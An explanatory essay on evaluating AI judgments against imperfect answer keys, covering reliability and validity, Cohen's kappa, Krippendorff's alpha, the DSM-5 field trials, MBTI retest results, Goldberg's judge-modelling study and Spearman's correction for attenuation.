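# Scoring AI judgments against unreliable reference instruments

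## What it means to score a judgment against a fallible reference

Developers usually measure an AI system's accuracy by comparing its answers with an answer key. For arithmetic the key is correct, so every mismatch is a mistake by the system. Many other judgments have no such key. To test whether a model can infer someone's personality, recognise a disease on a scan or spot a hateful comment, an evaluator has to take the answers from a questionnaire, a doctor or a group of annotators, and all of these are sometimes wrong. When the model contradicts the radiologist, it loses a point whether it or the radiologist misread the scan.

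Psychologists and medical statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed, whenever they had to judge a new test against an old one. Most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

### Target, reference and judgment

The *target* is what the evaluator wants to know about a case, such as a person's actual trait or condition, whether or not anyone can observe it. The *reference* is the instrument, rater or panel whose output serves as the answer key. The *judgment* is the model's answer. A score compares the judgment with the reference because the evaluator can't compare it directly with the target.

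The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, draws the same distinction in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). It separates the "target condition", which a patient has or lacks, from the "reference standard", the best available method for finding out. Doctors, laboratories and regulators settle which method counts as best through opinion and practice, and the agency accepts that even an established standard can be wrong for a noticeable share of patients. When a test maker can only compare its test with a lesser method, the agency asks it to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of *sensitivity* (the share of patients with the condition who test positive) and *specificity* (the share of patients without it who test negative). The calculations are the same, but the new names keep readers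 from mistaking agreement for correctness.

The gap between reference and target varies from task to task. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to labelling records of AI behaviour, separates features with an objective value, such as whether a tool call succeeded, from features such as harmfulness or tone, which need several human graders because graders often disagree. Sometimes the target has no settled definition. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure. It classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, giving "harmlessness" as one example. In such cases, an evaluator has to decide what to measure before better raters can help.

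### Reliability, validity and two sorts of error

Someone who weighs 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute and reads 69.1, 70.4 and 70.8. Some readings are too low and others too high. This is *random error*, and averaging many readings removes most of it. A second scale shows 72.0 every time. This is *systematic error*, which has the same direction on every reading, so the average of a thousand readings is still 72.0.

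*Reliability* is how consistent an instrument's or rater's results are when someone repeats the measurement under equivalent conditions. The second scale is more reliable, although its readings are further from the truth on average. *Validity* is how well an instrument measures the target rather than something else. Even a flawless scale has poor validity as a measure of body fat, because a muscular rower can weigh as much as someone with far more fat.

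For numerical measurements, a simple way to write this down is

$$\text{reading} = \text{target} + \text{systematic error} + \text{random error}.$$

Repeating the measurement reveals the last term but not the middle one. With yes-or-no labels, a tired annotator who clicks the wrong button flips labels at random, while one who thinks sarcasm is never hateful flips the label on every hateful sarcastic comment. Two annotators who share that belief will agree perfectly on sarcastic comments and get the hateful ones wrong. For this reason *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, recommends backing up agreement between raters with other evidence, such as whether their labels predict the outcome that matters. Enlarging a study does not reduce bias either, as the FDA points out.

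### One hundred cases

If a reference is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a model is right in 90, and their errors are independent, we expect both to be right in 72 cases (0.8 × 0.9 = 72%), only the model in 18, only the reference in 8, and neither in 2. Independence means that the model is equally likely to be wrong whether the reference is right or wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
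|---|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 72 (agree) | 8 (disagree) | 80 |
| Reference wrong | 18 (disagree) | 2 (agree) | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two cases where both are wrong count as agreements because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. So the model and the reference agree on 74 cases and disagree on 26. The evaluator, who sees only the reference, reports a score of 74% for a model that is right 90% of the time. The model was right in 18 of the 26 cases scored as mistakes. Even a perfect model would score only 80%, because it would match the reference only in the 80 cases where the reference is right.

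Write $r$ for the reference's accuracy and $m$ for the model's. Under the same assumptions,

$$\text{score} = rm + (1-r)(1-m).$$

With $r = 0.8$ this comes to $0.2 + 0.6m$, so a real improvement of ten points in the model raises its score by only six. A coin-flipper scores 50% and a perfect judge scores 80%, so the range from guessing to perfect judgment is only thirty points.

The formula also gives the same score if $r$ and $m$ are swapped. If the model is right in 80 cases and the reference in 90, the score is again 74%. An evaluator who knows only the score therefore cannot tell whether the model is better or worse than the reference. The FDA also warns test makers that poor agreement with an imperfect method may mean that the new test is better or that it is bad, and that statistics alone cannot show which. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reaches a similar result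 for people who check AI outputs. If their reliability is unknown, one label per output is generally not enough to determine the model's accuracy without further assumptions or repeat labels.

The example depends heavily on the model's errors being independent of the reference's, and real errors often aren't, for instance when a model has learned from the reference's own labels. It also depends on there being only two possible answers. With five options, the model and the reference can both be wrong but give different answers, so some cases where both are wrong become disagreements.

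### What a disagreement can mean, and an agreement

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without advice from a deliberately imperfect classifier. They scored the students' decisions against the labels in a public repository, then against those of a new panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents. By the repository's labels, the advice raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. The panel found only 27 of the images clear enough to label, and on those the gain was smaller, from 78.4% to 80.8%, and not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the difference from the repository results came from dropping the other 23 images rather than from relabelling the 27. The panel is also fallible, since its members often disagreed before they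 conferred, and they graded more severely on average than the repository. Baltay and colleagues present it as a competing expert reference, without claiming that it is the true one.

When a model and a reference disagree, the model is often wrong, but sometimes the reference is. The panel saw osteoarthritis in five knees that the repository listed as healthy, and the classifier had flagged three of them. Students agreed with the classifier on those three in 101 trials, all of which were errors by the repository's labels. A reference can also be wrong when the right answer is a matter of plain fact. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, recounts how Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had its score on the benchmark CORE-Bench raised after its answers revealed bugs in the automatic grader.

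A model and its reference can also disagree because they are answering different questions. Kucharski's main example is GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that annotators tagged with emotions. Five people read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers. GoEmotions kept any emotion that at least two annotators had chosen, so the official label became "approval", which three of the five had not picked. A model that answers "relief" may have a fair idea of what the writer felt, but it is marked wrong because the reference records which tag at least two strangers chose.

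Some cases have no single right answer, and the panel's 23 unclear knees may be among them. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three radiologists with the majority vote of five others on chest X-rays. The three matched the majority 95% of the time on findings where the five agreed most strongly, and 63% of the time where the five had split three to two. If a profession divides three to two on a finding, one more member will side with the majority about three times in five, so the drop is not evidence of less skill.

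When a judgment agrees with the reference, either both are right or both are wrong in the same way. The classifier labeled two of the five disputed knees "healthy", as the repository did. Students accepted that advice in 51 trials and were marked correct every time, though by the panel's grades they had missed the disease. In the 100-case example, only 2 of the 74 agreements are shared errors, because the model's errors are independent of the reference's. Without independence, the number can be much larger. Very high agreement is then suspicious, because no model in that example can score above 80% without repeating some of the reference's mistakes.

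### How a test can overtake its reference

A test can earn more trust than the reference used to validate it, as Cronbach and Meehl (1955) showed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. The usual way to validate a test is to give it to some people, obtain an independent measure of the same people, and compute the correlation. Psychologists call the independent measure the criterion, and it serves as the reference. Cronbach and Meehl objected that the criterion is often no more trustworthy than the test. Suppose a psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in a certain figure are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient counts no dots, yet the psychiatrist rates him rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots, they observed, may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. If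 several tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate, the sensible conclusion is that they all pick up some common factor, and the correlations give no reason to treat the psychiatrist's ratings as the standard.

Their best example of a test that overtook its criterion is the thermometer. People first had a notion of temperature because some things feel hotter than others, so touch was the original criterion, and a column of mercury was worth attention only because it rose when things felt hotter. But observers agreed closely when they read the mercury. Melting points that seemed irregular to the touch came out nearly constant, and gas pressure rose almost linearly with the reading. Finally, the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then, people trusted the thermometer over touch when the two disagreed. Touch had shown roughly what to measure, but the case for trusting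 the thermometer over it rested on better reliability, simpler laws and a theory.

Cronbach and Meehl described the same change with Binet's intelligence scale, which psychologists kept at first because its scores tended to agree with schoolteachers' opinions. By 1955, they wrote, if a child scored 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, a psychologist would trust the score and ask what was distorting the teachers' view. This case is weaker than the thermometer because intelligence testing had nothing like the kinetic theory behind it. Age and popularity are also not enough to justify trusting a test over the judgments it was first checked against. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few researchers did the work Cronbach and Meehl asked for, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

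A second route appeared fifteen years later and needed no new theory. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. They worked from 861 profiles on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire scored here on 11 scales. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to predict *that psychologist's ratings*, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then correlated both the ratings and the formula's predictions with the diagnoses that the hospitals and clinics had given. For 86% of the psychologists, the formula's predictions correlated more strongly with the diagnoses than their own ratings did. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 72% of the formulas still did better than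 the psychologists they modelled.

How can a copy beat the original? Clinicians are inconsistent. They get bored, tired or distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on different days. A formula fitted to hundreds of ratings keeps the judge's general policy and averages out the lapses. It also discards any real insight that a weighted sum cannot express, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Goldberg's equation for the difference in validity is

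$$\Delta = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

Here $R_s$ is how well the formula predicts the judge's own ratings, $R_e$ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas, and $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. For the average psychologist these were 0.77, 0.46, 0.68 and 0.08. The first term, the gain from consistency, is about 0.07, and the second, the insight thrown away, is about 0.05. The correlation with the diagnoses therefore rose only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31.

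Goldberg's method removes only random error. If all the psychologists misread a scale in the same way, the formulas reproduce that error. The method also did not improve on the average rating of all 29 psychologists, which reached 0.35 while the formula based on it reached 0.33, because averaging had already cancelled most of the noise. Later work also found that formulas improve modestly on judges. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies and found that formulas beat the judges in 42 of 52 tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07, but for expert judges it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

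Goldberg's "accuracy" was agreement with a fallible reference, since the answer key consisted of other clinicians' diagnoses. The study contains inventories and diagnoses, two of the three kinds of reference that evaluators of AI judgments rely on most. The third is annotations. *Inventories*, such as the MMPI, are standard questionnaires scored by a fixed rule, and their target is usually a trait. *Diagnoses* are categories that a clinician or a panel assigns after examining a case, and their target is a condition that the patient has or lacks. *Annotations* are labels that people, often several per item and often paid by the task, attach to texts, images or the outputs of other AI systems. Their target may be a plain fact about the item, or something like offensiveness, which is hard to separate from how people react to it.

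## How reliable inventories, diagnoses and annotations are

If someone repeated the work behind an answer key, some of the answers would change. Reliability coefficients measure how much. There are several coefficients because researchers can repeat the work in different ways. They can give the same questionnaire a month later, ask other questions about the same trait, or have another doctor examine the same patient. Each method reveals only some of the errors.

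### Coefficients for scores

The most direct way to check a numerical score is to give the same people the same questionnaire twice and correlate the results. This *test-retest correlation* falls when moods, guesses or careless answers change people's scores relative to one another, but not when everyone's score shifts by the same amount. If five people score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and each scores ten points more the second time, the correlation is a perfect 1, although nobody got the same score twice.

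The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) can detect that shift. In its "absolute agreement" form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{occasion}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

In the example, the differences between people contribute a variance of 250, the ten-point shift contributes 50, and there is no other error, so the ICC is 250/300, or 0.83. When the formula is applied to raters instead of occasions, a rater who grades everyone too severely lowers the ICC in the same way. A second form of the ICC, "consistency", excludes such shifts and would be 1 here.

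A reader also needs to know whether an ICC describes one rater or the average of several. If single ratings have reliability $r$ and the raters' errors are independent, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Five raters with a reliability of 0.40 each therefore have a reliability of 0.77 as a group.

*Cronbach's alpha* needs only one sitting. It treats each question on a scale as a small test of the same trait and measures how well the questions agree, which psychologists call internal consistency. For $k$ questions,

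$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum \sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}\right).$$

When all the questions have equal variance, alpha is given by the formula for $r_k$, with $r$ as the average correlation between two questions. If that average is 0.3, ten questions give an alpha of 0.81 and forty give 0.94. A high alpha can therefore come from a long questionnaire whose questions are only loosely related, or from a short one that asks nearly the same thing repeatedly.

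Alpha also does not measure stability over time. Someone who fills in an extraversion scale after a miserable week may answer all ten questions gloomily. Alpha stays high because the answers agree with one another, even though they may all change a week later. None of these coefficients detects systematic error either, such as everyone overstating their own conscientiousness by the same amount on every occasion.

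### Coefficients for categories

For diagnoses and labels, the simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of cases in which two raters choose the same category. Its weakness is that raters often agree by luck, especially when one answer is much more common than the rest. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, $p_e$, is what we would expect if each rater gave every answer as often as before but handed the answers out to cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two pairs of raters who each agree on 90 of 100 cases can get very different kappas:

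| | Even split | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

Cohen's kappa depends on more than how often raters agree, and many researchers regard this as a defect. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* points out that doctors want to know whether a colleague would reach the same diagnosis, and that kappa can be low when agreement is high. Xie (2013) objects that kappa varies dramatically at the same rate of agreement, depending on how common the category is and how much the raters differ in their use of it.

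The defence of kappa is that 90% agreement on a rare category isn't impressive. In the right-hand column, at least one rater said yes in 15 cases, and both did in only 5. A third rater who said no to every case without reading any would agree with either of them 90% of the time, but with a kappa of zero.

This is a good defence of kappa as a description of a set of labels, but kappa is misleading as a description of the raters. Two raters who are each right 95% of the time, on positive and negative cases alike, and whose errors are independent, agree on 90.5% of cases whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the cases are positive and 0.45 if one in twenty is. The raters are equally skilled in both samples, but in the second, half of their positive labels are wrong. Kappa depends on the cases as well as the raters, so comparing kappas from samples with very different mixes is risky.

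Kappa can also rise when two raters differ more in how often they say yes, even if they agree on the same number of cases, and this property is harder to defend. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 cases. If one says yes 60 times and the other 70 times, kappa is 0.13. If they say yes 60 and 30 times, kappa is 0.26, because the agreement expected by chance is lower.

Rare categories can lower kappa in real data too. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports on 60 people who each had a structured interview twice. The two interviews agreed on whether a person had any anxiety disorder for 78% of people, with a kappa of 0.55. For social anxiety disorder they agreed for 80%, but kappa was only 0.29, because only 4 of the 16 people who received that diagnosis received it both times. The simplest remedy is to publish the whole table, or to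 report agreement on yes and on no separately. In the rare-category example above, the second rater agrees with a yes half the time and with a no 94% of the time.

Percent agreement and kappa also don't detect bias that all the raters share. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) describes a project from about fifty years ago that found American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones. Kappa within each country could still have been high.

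### Personality inventories

Most personality researchers describe people by the Big Five traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. Gnambs (2014), in *A meta-analysis of dependability coefficients*, collected 682 test-retest correlations for Big Five questionnaires from 74 samples totaling 14,923 people, all retested within two months of the first test. The median correlation was 0.82, with extraversion scales the most dependable and agreeableness scales slightly less so. An earlier review by Viswesvaran and Ones, *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment* (2000), covered 848 such correlations and found lower averages, from 0.69 for agreeableness to 0.76 for extraversion. Gnambs's two-month limit may explain some of the gap, since it gave people less time to change.

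The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into 16 types. It has four scales, such as extraversion versus introversion, and gives each person one letter per scale, which together form a type such as ISTJ. Its scales are about as reliable as Big Five scales, although critics often call the test unreliable. The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes it, reports alphas of 0.87 to 0.89 in a global sample of 16,773 people. Among 1,721 people who took it again within 15 weeks, the retest correlations were 0.81 to 0.86. But the company also reports that only about half of people get the same four letters on a retest.

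Both results can be true because the scoring cuts each scale in two. A small random error can reclassify someone just on the introverted side of the line as an extravert. If scores follow a bell curve and the cut falls in the middle, correlations of this size imply that each letter stays the same for about 81% of people. All four letters then stay the same for about 43%, close to the half that the company reports.

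The company answers that random assignment would reproduce the whole type only 6.25% of the time, that 90% of people keep at least three letters, and that the letter that changes is usually the least clear one. It adds that nobody reports how often a whole Big Five profile recurs. These are reasonable points about the questionnaire, but they don't make the four-letter type a usable answer key. About half the types would change on a second sitting, so an evaluator does better to keep the four scores.

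Independent retest figures for the MBTI are scarce. *A 25 Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis* covers research on Form M, one version of the test. In its summary of the review, the Myers & Briggs Foundation acknowledges that the review found no retest studies outside the publisher's manual, but says it missed several from the early 2000s.

### Telling real change from error

A retest correlation counts every difference between two sittings as error, but some of the differences may be real changes in the person. A depressed patient may recover, and the meta-analysis *Personality Stability and Change* notes that personality is partly stable and partly changeable throughout life. For one version of the MBTI, the publisher reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 after a month and 0.57 to 0.81 after four years. Much of that drop probably reflects people who changed, since the questionnaire did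 not become less precise.

Shortening the interval between interviews leaves less time for change, but *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview*, a 2025 study of personality disorder interviews, warns that patients may remember the first interview and try to match their earlier answers, or deliberately vary them. Matching makes the instrument look more reliable than it is. Interviewers can also become stricter, more lenient or tired.

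One solution is to vary the interval. Revelle and Condon, in a guide to reliability coefficients, recommend combining immediate and delayed retests, which helps to separate lasting traits from passing states. With three sittings there is also a simple formula. Random error lowers all three correlations equally, whereas gradual change lowers the correlation between the first and third sittings most. If the instrument is equally reliable each time,

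$$\text{reliability} = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}.$$

If the correlation is 0.70 between neighbouring sittings and 0.60 between the first and the third, the reliability is (0.70 × 0.70)/0.60, or 0.82. Dividing 0.60 by 0.82 gives 0.73, the estimated correlation between people's actual traits at the first and third sittings. The method assumes that errors are independent from one sitting to the next and that change builds up step by step. It fails if people remember their answers, or if they have a bad month and then return to normal.

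Texts and images avoid half of this difficulty because they don't change over time. If an annotator labels the same comment differently on two occasions, the difference comes from the annotator.

### The DSM-5 field trials

Before publishing the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association tested whether clinicians could apply the new criteria consistently. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports the results from eleven academic centres. At each centre, the researchers recruited ordinary patients, including those with several disorders or unclear symptoms, and randomly assigned each one to two clinicians. The clinicians, who did not know of any earlier diagnosis, each interviewed the patient separately in their usual way and then filled in a computerised checklist of symptoms. The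 two interviews took place between four hours and two weeks apart.

Having two clinicians interview a patient separately is a more demanding test of their agreement than having them judge the same recorded interview, as many earlier studies did. In separate interviews, as in real clinics, clinicians may disagree because the patient told them different things.

Of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients for a usable estimate, 14 had kappas of 0.40 or more and three were below 0.20. The kappa for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.75. Major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, had a kappa of 0.28 in adults (0.20 to 0.35), and generalized anxiety disorder had a kappa of 0.20 (0.02 to 0.36).

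A kappa of this type, which assumes that both clinicians make the diagnosis equally often, converts into something easier to picture. If a share $P$ of patients receives a diagnosis, a second clinician will confirm a positive diagnosis with probability $\kappa + P(1-\kappa)$, and will make the diagnosis in a patient whom the first clinician cleared with probability $P(1-\kappa)$. Applied to the figures for single sites, this gives:

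| Diagnosis and site | Kappa | Share diagnosed | Second clinician agrees with a yes | Second clinician overturns a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD, Houston | 0.69 | 42% | 82% | 13% |
| Major depression, Houston | 0.25 | 36% | 52% | 27% |
| Generalized anxiety, Pennsylvania | 0.20 | 20% | 36% | 16% |

When a model is scored against one Houston clinician's diagnoses of depression, a second clinician would confirm only about half of the positive diagnoses in the answer key.

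To explain why depression did so badly, Regier and colleagues point to patients who have several disorders at once. If one clinician diagnoses PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems, and a second decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms, they agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three. At the Houston site, few patients with any of these four conditions had only one of them. New wording can't be the reason, because the criteria for depression had not changed since the previous edition.

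The results also varied greatly between centres. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, and for mild neurocognitive disorder it was 0.76 at Mayo and 0.18 at UCLA. The ranking of diagnoses by reliability is also unstable. *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025) pooled 93 studies. PTSD, which had done well in the field trials, had the lowest kappa of the disorders reported, at 0.60, and anxiety disorders had 0.65. The individual studies differed far more than chance would explain, so a published kappa does not reliably predict agreement at a new clinic, and is even less reliable for a new dataset.

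### How much reliability is enough

The argument over the DSM-5 field trials began before the results were out, when Helena Kraemer, a statistician on the DSM-5 team, and colleagues proposed in January 2012 what kappas to expect. A kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "cause for celebration". A realistic goal was 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They argued that psychiatric diagnosis should not have to be more reliable than the rest of medicine, where comparable studies had found kappas of 0.36 to 0.60 for spotting anaemia from the lining of the eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children, and 0.07 to 0.26 for pelvic examinations.

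In *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012) replied that this lowered the standard for reliability. Spitzer and Williams had run the field trial for the third edition, the DSM-III, in the 1970s. They wrote that kappas below 0.4 were poor by the usual standard, and that their own trial had reached 0.66 overall when two clinicians saw patients separately. They also noted that the researchers who studied skin infections had themselves called their result "poor". Critics outside the profession repeated the complaint, and Mad in America, in *How Reliable is the DSM-5?*, accused the manual's authors of unfairly changing the criteria.

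In a reply printed with the letter, Kraemer and colleagues said the old figures were inflated. Clinicians in the DSM-III trial had chosen which patients to include, and the organisers had trusted them not to confer. Only three diagnostic categories appeared to have 25 or more cases. Four of the published kappas were a perfect 1.00, each based on three or fewer patients.

They were right that the old trial's kappa, which came from three patients, is no benchmark. Their comparison with the rest of medicine is weaker. Low agreement about pelvic examinations shows what doctors manage in practice, but it doesn't show that a diagnosis with the same kappa is good enough for any particular purpose. The published trials were a little stricter than the proposal. Regier and colleagues labelled kappas from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" rather than acceptable, and conceded that one assessment may not be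 enough for diagnoses with kappas between 0.20 and 0.59.

Verbal labels for kappa don't show whether an instrument is reliable enough. A kappa of 0.5 is "good" in the DSM-5 trials but "moderate" on the scale in *Validity and reliability of the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a 2025 study that uses 0.60 as its threshold for good reliability and calls that number arbitrary. How reliable a diagnosis needs to be depends on its use. Noisy diagnoses may still show that one large group of patients is sicker than another, yet be useless for deciding whether a model was right about a particular patient. Noise in the reference also weakens its correlation with a model's answers.

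### Annotations and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have both judged every case. Annotation projects rarely look like that: hundreds of people may take part, each labelling a few items. *Krippendorff's alpha*, which has nothing to do with Cronbach's, handles any number of raters and missing labels:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between people who labelled the same item and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the labels were shuffled across items. It also allows some disagreements to count more than others. On a five-point scale of toxicity, with squared distances, a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2.

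Boberg and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well doctors agreed on psychiatric diagnoses, which is similar to a large annotation task. They wrote or adapted nine descriptions of patients and sent two, chosen at random, to each doctor. The doctors, from 19 countries, picked a diagnosis from a list of 30, and 1,038 of them gave 1,902 answers. Two doctors who read the same description agreed 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance, and alpha was 0.48. Anything under 0.67 is poor by Krippendorff's own convention, although 0.48 would fall in the DSM-5 trials' "good" range. Alpha was 0.50 for fully qualified psychiatrists and 0.45 for trainees, a difference small enough to be chance, and years of experience made no significant difference.

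Conditions were better than in most annotation work. The raters were doctors working in psychiatry, and a manual sets out the criteria for each diagnosis. People who label a Reddit comment as hateful or toxic usually have less training and a looser definition. The texts were also designed to contain the information needed for a diagnosis, and related diagnoses counted as the same answer, which raised agreement. However, nobody told the doctors to work through the criteria systematically.

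Agreement varied widely between case descriptions. For one, 94% of the doctors chose bipolar disorder, so two of them would agree almost nine times in ten. For another, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia, so two doctors would agree only about a third of the time. An evaluator who saw only the overall alpha would not know which labels to trust.

The disagreements followed a pattern. Doctors who missed schizophrenia tended to focus on a prominent symptom, such as obsessions, and give too little weight to signs of psychosis. Boberg and colleagues wrote the 41-to-37 case as schizophrenia, and a panel of senior psychiatrists confirmed it, but the paper describes these diagnoses as points of comparison, not definitive truth. In two of the nine cases, the most common answer differed from the intended one. Each description had already drawn about 210 answers, so asking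 more doctors of the same kind would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't show which side was right.

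## How noise in the reference weakens a correlation

When a model and its reference both give numbers, evaluators usually report the correlation between them. Random error in either set of numbers pulls that correlation towards zero, an effect called *attenuation*. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for calculating the size of the loss from only the reliabilities of the two sets.

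### Spearman's formula

Suppose a model estimates people's extraversion and an evaluator compares the estimates with questionnaire scores. Each questionnaire score is the sum of the person's *true score* and a random error. The true score is the average the person would get over infinitely many independent repetitions of the questionnaire. It can differ from the person's actual extraversion, because someone who always overstates how outgoing they are has a true score that is too high. The model's estimate for each person also has a true score, which is its average over infinitely many runs.

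Suppose the questionnaire scores have a variance of 100, with 80 from true scores and 20 from random error, so their reliability is 0.80. Suppose the model's estimates also have a variance of 100, with 90 from true scores and 10 from error, so their reliability is 0.90. If the two sets of true scores correlate at 0.60, the observed correlation can be calculated in three steps.

1. The covariance of the true scores is their correlation times their standard deviations: 0.60 × √80 × √90 = 50.9.
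2. Errors that are unrelated to each other and to the true scores add nothing to the covariance, so the observed scores also have a covariance of 50.9.
3. The errors do add to the spread. The observed correlation is the covariance divided by the observed standard deviations, which are both 10, so it is 50.9/100, or 0.51.

In general,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{reference}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{model}}}.$$

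A model that predicted everyone's true score on this questionnaire exactly would have a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1, but its correlation with the observed scores would be only √0.80, or about 0.89. A model that instead predicted how extraverted people actually are would fall below 0.89 if some people overstate their extraversion more than others.

According to *A standard for test reliability in group research*, noise also multiplies the gap between two groups, measured in standard deviations, by the square root of the reliability. A true gap of 0.50 would appear as 0.45 on this questionnaire. Testing more people would make the estimate more precise, but it would still converge on 0.45.

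Real data show the same effect. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (2024) took pairs of measures with plenty of data, discarded some of it to lower the measures' reliability, and recalculated the correlation 1,000 times at each level of reliability. On average, the less reliable versions gave correlations below the true one.

### Noise in the model's own answers

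Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different estimate on each run. A test-retest correlation between two runs measures this noise, and averaging runs reduces it, as averaging does for human raters. If one run has a reliability of 0.90, the average of five has a reliability of 0.98, which raises the observed correlation in the example from 0.51 to 0.53.

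Noise between runs can be very small. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 language models a questionnaire about their own behaviour 30 times. Scores from the first 15 runs correlated with scores from the last 15 at 0.965 or higher. But when short scenarios replaced the questionnaire's statements, the models' rankings were unrelated to their rankings on the original format, with an average correlation of −0.07. Repeating one prompt measures how much the answers vary from run to run, but not how much they depend on the form of the question.

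Whether to correct for the model's noise depends on how people will use the model. If users will see a single run, the model's inconsistency is part of its performance, and the evaluator should correct only for noise in the reference. In the example, this gives 0.51/√0.80, or 0.57. Correcting for both gives 0.60, which applies if users average the model's answers over many runs.

### Correcting for attenuation, and how it goes wrong

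Turned round, the formula estimates the true correlation:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{reference}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{model}}}}.$$

The correction is easy to calculate, but it is only as accurate as the reliabilities used. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.70 between static and dynamic ratings of people's attractiveness. Assuming a retest reliability of 0.73 for both, the corrected correlation is 0.96. Using another published reliability, 0.84, lowers the corrected correlation to 0.83. The meta-analysis advises against treating either number as a close approximation of the true correlation.

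The right reliability coefficient counts as error whatever the evaluator considers error. For a lasting trait, Cronbach's alpha therefore tends to correct too little, because it doesn't count day-to-day changes in mood as error. A retest correlation over several years corrects too much.

The second step of the derivation also fails if the two errors are related. Suppose people fill in the questionnaire on a bad day, and the model bases its estimates on diary entries from the same day. Both errors then reflect the same mood, which inflates the observed correlation, and the correction enlarges that inflation. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the observed correlation in the example rises from 0.51 to 0.58, and the corrected value is 0.68 instead of the true 0.60.

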